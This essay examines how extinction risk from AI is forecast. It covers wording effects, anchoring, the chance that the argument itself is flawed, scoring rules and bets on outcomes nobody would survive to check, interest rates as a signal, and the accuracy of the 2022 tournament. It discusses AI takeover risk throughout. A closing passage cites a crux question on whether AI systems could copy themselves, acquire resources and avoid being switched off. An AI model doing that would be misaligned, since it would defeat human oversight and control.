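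AI Impacts argues that the researchers it surveyed gave more stable answers, with medians of 5% or 10% on four differently worded questions. But all four questions asked for percentages, so this agreement doesn't rule out that the format affected the answers. Grace's other arguments are better. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would pick 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe they all meant something minuscule. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher answers, despite having had more time to notice a mistake of that size.

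AI researchers are still sensitive to wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey that used two ways of asking when AI would reach a milestone. Some researchers gave the year by which it had a 50% chance of happening, for example, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed for every prediction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that such changes can move a forecast for the arrival of advanced AI by ten to fifteen years. That is a serious error for anyone planning ahead, but it is far smaller than the graduates' shift.

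The tournament's AI experts may also have been influenced by a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk that the organisers gave participants. Four of the estimates were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One reader of the results suspected that the list had anchored the experts, meaning that they started from its numbers and adjusted too little. Their final median for extinction was 3%. A participant who had given 22% suspected that the list had also held estimates down, because people didn't want to seem more extreme than the best-known pessimists. The superforecasters saw the same list and still gave a median of 0.38%, so anchoring can explain the gap between the groups only if the experts were much easier to sway. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the tournament's own medians will anchor future forecasters, who could then appear to agree without having learned anything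 new.

People usually ignore very unlikely events but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them (Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*). Asking about extinction could therefore raise the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to study this with simulated worlds, in which researchers can find the true probability of an event by running the same world many times.

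The institute published a study of this kind in November 2026, using AI models as the forecasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models descriptions of simulated cities and asked about events such as disasters. The researchers then ran each city forward 1,000 times. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated the probabilities by less, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked.

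Part of that error comes from the study's design. The researchers picked out the rare events by their true probabilities, which the models had no access to, so even a sensible forecaster would tend to guess too high on those questions. And 1,000 runs are too few to distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a billion. The study gives some reason to suspect that forecasters inflate small risks, but it does not measure how much people inflate the risk of extinction.

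### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Doubts about wording and bias might seem to favour the people who give very low figures. But anyone who distrusts estimates of AI risk should distrust "one in a million" as well, because it also depends on somebody's reasoning being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much difference this makes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

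P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An argument gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The first term of the formula is then about 0.000001, and the second is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The total is about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

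The table applies the formula to several figures. The first row is an example from Ord and colleagues, and the other rows use invented chances of a flaw and invented risks.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound | Chance of a serious flaw | Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | Just over one in a million |
| One in a million | 1% | 1% | About one in 10,000 |
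| 0.38% | 1% | 1% | 0.39% |
| 0.38% | 20% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 20% | 5% | 80% |

Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Experts also make mistakes when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of fifteen million tons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

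One of their cases is the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Before the collider started, the analysis put the chance of it creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about thirty steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the upper limit the analysis had put on the risk. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The analysis had treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but people can exist only where their planet has survived, so they could not have observed anything else. Nobody knew during those five years that the flaw was harmless, which became clear only when Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate came out even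 lower than the original.

Arguments about AI depend on predictions about technology and human behaviour, so they are surely more likely to contain a serious flaw than arguments in particle physics. David Thorstad's estimate of a one in five million chance of an AI takeover by 2070 was his overall judgement, so it should already account for the possibility that he is wrong. If he thought the risk would be even 1% were his reasoning mistaken, he would have to put the chance of such a mistake below one in 50,000. The seven tournament participants who answered exactly zero allowed no chance of a mistake.

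Very high estimates have the same weakness, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% comes from an argument, and humanity would have a 50% chance of survival if that argument were wrong. He must then put the chance that it is wrong below one in 5,000. Allowing for a flawed argument changes middling estimates much less, unless a flaw is likely and the risk would be very different if the argument were wrong.

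A sceptic can reduce the problem by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. The sceptics' arguments about AI are only partly independent, though, because a system much more capable than expected might make several of them fail at once.

The formula cannot produce a trustworthy number on its own, because someone still has to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can calculate that. For the same reason, nobody can confidently say that the risk is one in a million.

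### Acting without an agreed number

Governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not they trust the forecasts. AI Impacts argues that every policy is an implicit bet on a guess about the future. A government that rushes a technology is betting that the benefits outweigh the harms, even if it refuses to state the odds.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader also asked why policies should not have to work well if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. Some supporters of the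 precautionary principle agree that the risk can't be estimated but reach the opposite conclusion. As Morris describes their view, if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should act as if the risk were 0.001%. The two sides disagree about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, so distrusting the numbers doesn't settle which side is right.

Often a decision requires only a rough idea of the probability. Suppose a safety measure would do as much harm as 1,000 deaths but would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the measure is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above one in 800,000. Someone who says 0.38% and someone who says 50% should both support it. Suppose instead that a pause in AI development would halve the chance of extinction but delay medical advances, causing 40 million deaths. The pause is worthwhile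 only if the chance of extinction is above 1%, so it would be worthwhile at the AI experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because, with billions of lives at stake, even a tiny, made-up probability can justify drastic measures. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for being wrong is infinite. The comparison is a fair warning about the pause, because the case for pausing depends on whether the true figure is 0.4% or 3%, and nobody can tell which. It has less force against the cheap measure, because rejecting that measure requires being very sure that the risk is tiny.

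A range can show this uncertainty better than a single number. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, but prefers to show a whole distribution, because "means are misleading" when several uncertain probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The chance of disaster is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with each case equally likely. The average is 25%, although the chance is below 10% in three of the four cases. Someone who had to decide immediately should still use the 25%, but the range shows how valuable it would be to find out which case is real before deciding.

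*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can help policymakers. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting site with an obvious interest in the answer. The essay's summary says that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning instead of replacing it. A forecaster who says only that something is "a real possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens.

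Sarma and colleagues at RAND, writing about the arrival of AGI, suggest using forecasts mainly to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether it is plausible, how much damage it would do and whether anyone is ready. The RAND team also recommends deciding in advance which events should prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

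They add that a single probability gives little indication of whether any particular policy would change it. For asteroids, scientists can calculate the risk if nobody acts, then estimate how much a plan to deflect them would reduce it. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because the danger exists only if people build the systems, and companies already try to make their products controllable. Morris suggests asking for a separate forecast under each policy instead. The forecasts would still be guesses, but a government could compare them.

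## Scoring and betting on an outcome that nobody would survive to check

Forecasting tournaments usually work because the organisers eventually find out what happened and reward the most accurate forecasters, which gives people a reason to think hard and report what they believe. Forecasters don't have that incentive when the question is whether AI will kill everyone, because nobody could award a prize after human extinction. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for such rewards, and a few people have bet on the end of the world.

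### Why honesty stops paying

The most common way to grade a probability is the Brier score. Write q for the probability a forecaster reports, count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and square the difference between them. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the event occurs, and lower scores are better. To turn the score into a reward, subtract it from 1. If the forecaster's true belief is p, the expected reward is

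p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²)

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a reward of 0.84 for reporting 20%, 0.80 for reporting 0% and 0.75 for reporting 50%.

If the event is extinction, nobody collects the first part of that reward. The expected reward shrinks to

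(1 − p)(1 − q²)

which is highest at q = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. The person who believes 20% now expects 0.768 for honesty and 0.80 for reporting zero. Someone who thought extinction was 99% likely would also do best by reporting zero.

People with low estimates have little to gain by reporting zero instead of what they believe. If a perfect score earned $1,000, someone who believed 0.38% would gain about one cent in expectation by reporting zero, someone who believed 3% would gain 87 cents, and someone who believed 50% would gain $125. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about the 2022 tournament, where the probabilities were so low that forecasters had little reason to shade them. The lack of a reward after extinction is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. It could matter more for someone who thinks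 extinction is likely, and it gives everyone less reason to put effort into their forecasts.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive to report zero. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. This separates small probabilities much better than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in a thousand and another who gave it one in a million get almost identical Brier scores, but their logarithmic scores are about −6.9 and −13.8. Anyone who called the event impossible gets minus infinity, which no later score can offset. This penalty is a good deterrent to overconfidence about rare disasters that leave survivors, but nobody would be around to suffer it after extinction, so reporting zero would still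 be the best strategy.

Some scholars would go further and penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because missing a real danger is the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues oppose this because they want forecasters to report unbiased probabilities and policymakers to decide afterwards how much weight to give the worst outcomes. The heavier penalty also could not be applied after extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

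Prediction markets have the same problem. Traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and observers usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. A contract that pays $1 on human extinction is worth nothing to its holder, who will be dead when it pays, so its price should stay near zero whether traders put the chance at 0.1% or 90%. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, is no more informative. Its holder receives $1 in every future where they could spend it, so it is worth about as much as a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date. Traders might still pay a few cents for the extinction contract if they hoped to resell it next month to someone more afraid of extinction, but then the price would depend on their guesses about other traders' fears.

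Survivors could score forecasts of a partial catastrophe, though the incentive to understate the risk returns as the death toll rises. Suppose a disaster would kill a share d of humanity, and the forecaster is as likely to die as anyone else. The report with the highest expected Brier reward is then

q = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The table applies this to someone who gives the disaster a 12% chance, the AI experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

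| Share of people killed | Report with the highest expected reward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 0.14% |
| Everyone | 0% |

At the usual threshold for a catastrophe, the distortion is about one percentage point, which is small compared with the disagreements between forecasters. The calculation assumes that the organisers and their records also survive, and that money keeps its value. That is plausible after a disaster that kills one person in ten, but much less so after one that kills nine in ten.

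### What reaching 2100 would prove

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be a weak test of most of today's extinction forecasts. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 0.4% gave survival a 99.6% chance, and someone who put it at 10% gave survival a 90% chance. Survival would favour the lower forecast by the ratio of these two probabilities, 0.996/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. An observer who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would then give the lower one about a 53% chance of being the better guide.

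Humanity would have to survive about thirty independent tests of this kind before the evidence favoured the 0.4% forecast over the 10% forecast by 20 to 1. Against a 95% forecast, which gave survival only a 5% chance, reaching 2100 once would be enough to produce that ratio. Survivors could only ever see evidence against the pessimists, because nobody would be alive to see the optimists proved wrong. The deadline also matters, because someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030 will soon face a severe test, while someone who says 10% by 2100 may never face one.

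### Whether past survival is evidence of safety

People have also tried to learn from the record of disasters that humanity has escaped. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this record has the same flaw as the Brookhaven collider analysis, because disasters that leave no observers never appear in it. They called the missing part an "anthropic shadow".

If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced a 50% chance of a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten, it would strike about 500 planets and kill everyone on about 450 of them. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50, or about 9%, would have had the disaster. A historian who surveyed the survivors and took 9% as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. If the disaster always killed everyone, no survivors anywhere would have a record of it, however common it was.

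Survivors' records understate danger in this sense, but later critics have questioned whether that should make anyone more worried. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the missing catastrophes do not bias risk estimates the way ordinary survivorship bias does.

Suppose the people on one of these planets don't know whether the disaster's chance was 50% or 5%, and they find no trace of it in their history. Out of every 1,000 planets, 500 would end up with people and no disaster if the chance was 50%, and 950 would if it was 5%. The evidence therefore favours the safer possibility by 950 to 500, or 1.9 to 1. An outside observer who watched a planet escape the disaster would conclude the same, so the shadow has not distorted the inference.

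The distortion appears only if the survivors do not count their survival as evidence. They would then compare only planets with people on them. Of those, 91% have no disaster in their history if the chance of disaster was 50%, and 99.5% if it was 5%, so a history without disaster would favour the lower chance by only 1.1 to 1.

Surviving a danger should lower our estimate of it, by an amount that depends on how likely we were to die if the danger was real. The objection is that people could never have observed their own extinction, so they should not be surprised to be alive. The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad is a good reply. A prisoner whose fifty executioners all miss could not have observed being dead, but still has a strong reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

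Human survival so far is almost no evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, because pessimists and optimists both expected people to survive the systems that developers have already built. Survival to 2100 would be stronger evidence for the optimists if developers had been running superintelligent systems for decades by then.

### Bets paid in advance

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan announced such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he can still spend the $100 before the world ends.

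The terms are close to the strict definition of extinction. Caplan wins if biological humans are "still running around on the surface of the Earth", however few there are and whoever is in charge. He also wins if someone in control of an AI system deliberately uses it to end the world.

A bet like this has a break-even probability. Suppose the pessimist receives $100 now and repays $200 in ten years if humanity survives. With interest at 3% a year after inflation, that $200 is worth about $149 today. If the chance of doom is p, the pessimist expects to repay $149 × (1 − p) in today's money, which equals $100 when p is about 33%. Both sides therefore expect to gain if the pessimist puts p above 33% and the optimist puts it below.

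That calculation overstates what the bet reveals. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A pessimist who could borrow $100 from a bank at 3% would owe $134 after ten years, instead of the $200 owed under the bet. Extinction would cancel either debt, so the bank loan is better for the pessimist at every value of p.

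The optimist's side of the bet has a similar flaw. Money left in a savings account at 3% would grow to $134 if humanity survived and be useless if it didn't. Someone who planned to save the $100 anyway should therefore prefer the bet even if they expected doom. Caplan himself described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 in savings would double by 2030. The 33% figure is a fair guide only for people choosing between spending money now and having it later.

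Yudkowsky also warned against inferring his own probability from the bet's terms. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, on a Go match and the US presidential election, while Caplan had a perfect betting record. He proposed the bet half-jokingly, so that Caplan's luck would favor human survival.

Nobody else took the same offer for about nine years. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Greg Colbourn has now accepted $250 in return for repaying $500, again adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. Doubling money in under four years takes a return of roughly 19% a year. With interest at 3%, the bet breaks even if the chance of doom before 2030 is about 44%, so by that calculation only someone who thinks doom is at least that likely should accept. But Colbourn might have other reasons. A public bet draws attention to the danger, and someone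 trying to prevent a disaster may value money now far more than money later.

Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction by a particular date. It has much less force against someone who puts extinction at 10% over a century, because they will probably live to repay the loans.

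Small stakes also make it harder to learn anything from these bets. A hundred dollars over thirteen years is trivial for either party, and raising the stakes increases the risk that the pessimist won't pay. One commenter on the 2017 bet thought its value depended mostly on whether both men or their heirs would remember to settle it. Another suggested that Yudkowsky's risk of defaulting was connected to his beliefs about AI, so Caplan should reassess that risk as the technology developed.

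A third commenter described a more precise bet. He had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built misaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even if the chance of both happening is 1%. It comes closer to the disputed question of what happens after people build such a system, but someone who doubts that anyone will build one can take Yudkowsky's side without fearing extinction.

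Advance payment could in principle fix the Brier score too. An organiser would pay each forecaster 2q − q² immediately, where q is their stated probability of extinction, and a further 1 − 2q if humanity survived. If the second amount was negative, the forecaster would owe it to the organiser. Someone who said 20% would get 0.36 now and 0.60 later, while someone who said 90% would get 0.99 now and owe 0.80 later. As in an ordinary contest, forecasters would maximise their expected total by stating the probability they actually believe. But this works only if people value money now as much as money later, and if the pessimists can be relied on to repay what they owe.

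### Interest rates as a signal

The forum post *Betting on bad futures* observes that borrowing is a way to bet that the world will end soon, and lending a way to bet that it won't. If so, the whole bond market might contain a forecast. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this idea in a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save, and people who expect to be much richer have little reason to save either. When people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise. A standard approximation for the real interest rate is

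r ≈ ρ + γg + h

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as they get richer, and h is the annual chance that everyone dies.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applied the same reasoning to the markets of its day. It argued that AGI would raise interest rates whether it made the world rich or destroyed it, so low rates suggested that investors expected neither. Investment in chips and other inputs could also push rates up. The paper's conclusion is more than three years old, and AI has advanced enormously since.

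Under the formula, if every saver came to share Evan Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade, or about 1% a year, real interest rates would rise by about one percentage point. The AI experts' 3% by 2100 would add about 0.04 points and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 0.005 points, both too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market. Interest rates can therefore count against a widespread belief in imminent doom, but they can't help to choose between the forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

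A rise in rates would be just as hard to interpret. With γ equal to 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise rates by eight percentage points, far more than all but the most extreme fear of extinction would. Low rates also reflect only the expectations of the investors who hold most of the money in the market. *Betting on AI risk* recalls the economist Tyler Cowen asking why people who are sure of disaster don't act on it in the markets. One common answer is that they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but that is a bet on AI becoming powerful and profitable, and an optimist would have made just as much from it. The other is that markets cannot price something so unlike anything before it.

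Investors could profit from fear of extinction by selling long-term government bonds, whose prices would fall if that fear raised interest rates. They would benefit only if other investors became alarmed early enough for them to spend the profits. Someone who expected a sudden catastrophe that nobody else saw coming would have nothing to gain from the trade, so bond prices would not reflect that belief.

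### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, score forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. They divide people with strong track records into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The organisers can then pay the prizes within days, even for a question about the next century.

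The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to entrants in a newspaper contest who won by picking the faces that other entrants would find prettiest. Players in such a contest can settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these answers, nobody can gain by changing theirs. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same number, their only sensible strategy is to do the modelling too.

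The method did well in an experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third prizes drawn at random. On the main measure, people rewarded for matching the panel were as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy, but they did slightly worse on a stricter measure that used each person's whole range of predictions. Both groups were more accurate than the group with random prizes.

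That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. It's weaker evidence that the method would work for questions about extinction. The participants could look up recent figures for every question, and a careful person would expect other careful people to find the same ones, but forecasters have no such figures for AI killing everyone.

Karger and colleagues list several ways the method can fail, and suggest remedies. Friends on different teams could coordinate their answers, so organisers should keep membership anonymous. Forecasters might be lazy, so the members of each team should compete with one another to write the best explanations. Forecasters might ignore something important because they doubt that the other side knows it. Larger teams would make this less likely. If each of fifty people had a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all fifty would miss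 it would be about 0.5%.

A harder case is a forecaster who thinks everyone else is biased. Someone who privately puts extinction at 20%, but expects a panel of superforecasters to say 0.4%, will win the prize by predicting 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect bias from people with excellent records, but the two sides disagree partly about whether those records mean anything for AI.

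The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. According to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their scores depended on the predictions about other people, so the organisers had to trust them to report their own beliefs honestly. The people who scored best were less worried. The table gives median forecasts for 2100.

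| Group | Extinction by AI | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 3% | 12% |
| Best-scoring fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 0.24% | 3% |
| All superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 0.088% | 1.82% |

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the same pattern for every source of danger in the tournament. If people who understand other forecasters also understand the world better, the pattern is a reason to give the low figures more weight. There is some evidence that good reciprocal scorers do better on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they also do better on questions about the end of the century.

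Hadshar's less flattering explanation is that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have known what their friends would say.

That explains why superforecasters outscored experts, but not why the best scorers within each group were less worried than their colleagues. People often assume that others think much as they do. A participant with a low estimate would then guess that everyone's estimates were low, and be nearly right about the superforecasters, while a participant who believed 20% might guess too high for both groups. This habit could link low estimates to high scores even if low estimates were no more accurate. The five best-scoring experts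 gave estimates below the superforecasters' median for extinction, so they were probably not just copying it, but five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues call this kind of measure a "silver standard". They recommend trusting it only where it has helped to reduce error or predict real outcomes, which nobody can check for extinction by AI.

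### Markets that settle themselves

A market could also pay out on its own final price instead of waiting for an outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes researchers who did this with a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, because the replications were taking too long. The market's prices had been fairly accurate, but the traders had believed that the replication results would decide their winnings. When traders know from the start that only the final price counts, the market becomes a bubble with no underlying value, and they have no obvious reason to care about the truth.

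*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters without anyone checking the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last. The organiser pays most traders according to how much closer their forecast is to the final one than the previous trader's was. The last few traders get a flat fee. The final forecast is used for scoring because the last trader has seen all the others and so should have the best information available.

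Paying traders to agree with whoever comes next can reward lying, a problem the flat fee solves. Suppose the forecast stands at 50%, and a trader's private evidence moves their own belief to 49%. If they report 49% and the next trader has little to add, the two will agree on roughly that figure, which earns a score of −0.693. If the trader lies and reports 99%, the next one may believe it and repeat it, which earns −0.055, because agreeing on a near-certainty scores higher than agreeing on a figure near 50%. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore score each trader only against someone who comes late enough to have seen plenty of independent evidence, which would outweigh the lie.

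Honesty is then provably an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. If all the traders copy the same number, they earn nothing, because nobody improves on the forecast before theirs.

The proof assumes that traders are rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and hold pieces of evidence that are independent once the true answer is fixed. Economists make nearly the same assumptions about ordinary markets, but the assumptions look badly wrong for extinction by AI. Most forecasters have read the same few arguments, so even many of them may add little independent evidence. They also don't start from the same beliefs. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with a common prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, yet the worried and sceptical participants who argued for eight weeks in 2023 finished with forecasts more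 than a hundredfold apart. If people like them traded in a self-resolving market, its final price could depend heavily on which side traded last.

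## Whether nearer events can show who is right

Researchers can check a forecast about 2025 or 2030 decades before anyone learns whether humanity survives the century. If the people who did best on near questions also agreed with one another about extinction, that would be some reason to trust their extinction forecasts. Forecasters now have a long enough record for researchers to look for this pattern.

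### How the tournament's forecasters did

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the answers. Four of these questions concerned AI, and in all four cases AI performed better than either group of forecasters had thought likely.

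| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
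| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving unexpectedly fast, so the evidence is probably much weaker than that.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

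Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that projected no change or one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a mild reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's p(doom).

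The institute then compared people's accuracy with their estimates of various dangers by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The tournament participants who best predicted other people's answers had been less worried than their colleagues, but those who best predicted events had not.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and many were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, whereas if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one.

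### What a mistake about AI progress changes

Someone who underestimated benchmark scores has probably also underestimated the chance that developers will build capable AI, or at least expected it too late. But that is only the first of the three steps to extinction through an AI takeover, and the scores have little bearing on the other two, so correcting the mistake has a limited effect on the estimate of extinction. A forecaster who gave capable AI a 25% chance by 2100 and then became certain of it would at most quadruple their estimate, while one who started at 90% would raise it by at most a ninth.

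Many sceptics already thought highly capable AI was very likely to arrive this century. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the 2023 study that brought sceptical and worried forecasters together. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If the median sceptic became certain of such AI and nothing else changed, their 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe would rise to only about 0.13%.

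Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely if progress was rapid. But that increase depends on how well governments and companies cope, which benchmark scores don't measure.

### Looking for events that would change minds

In the 2023 study, whose 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants finished about 20 percentage points apart, the organisers also looked for nearer events that would settle the argument. They wanted cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. From roughly 250 ideas, they chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and turned four into questions that participants spent about an hour on.

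For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. The estimates for the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the person's overall estimate.

Suppose Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and the nearer event a 35% chance, and would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 28% if the event happened. To be consistent, she must lower that estimate to about 15.7% if the event doesn't happen. A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important, because people should expect to learn very little from an event that would greatly change their estimates but almost certainly won't happen.

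The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The organisers illustrated its effect with a typical pair, a sceptic who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and a worried participant who put it at 22.9%. If evaluators reached that conclusion, the worried participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's would barely move, widening the gap. If they didn't, the worried participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Weighing the two possibilities, the organisers expected the gap to shrink by about one percentage point.

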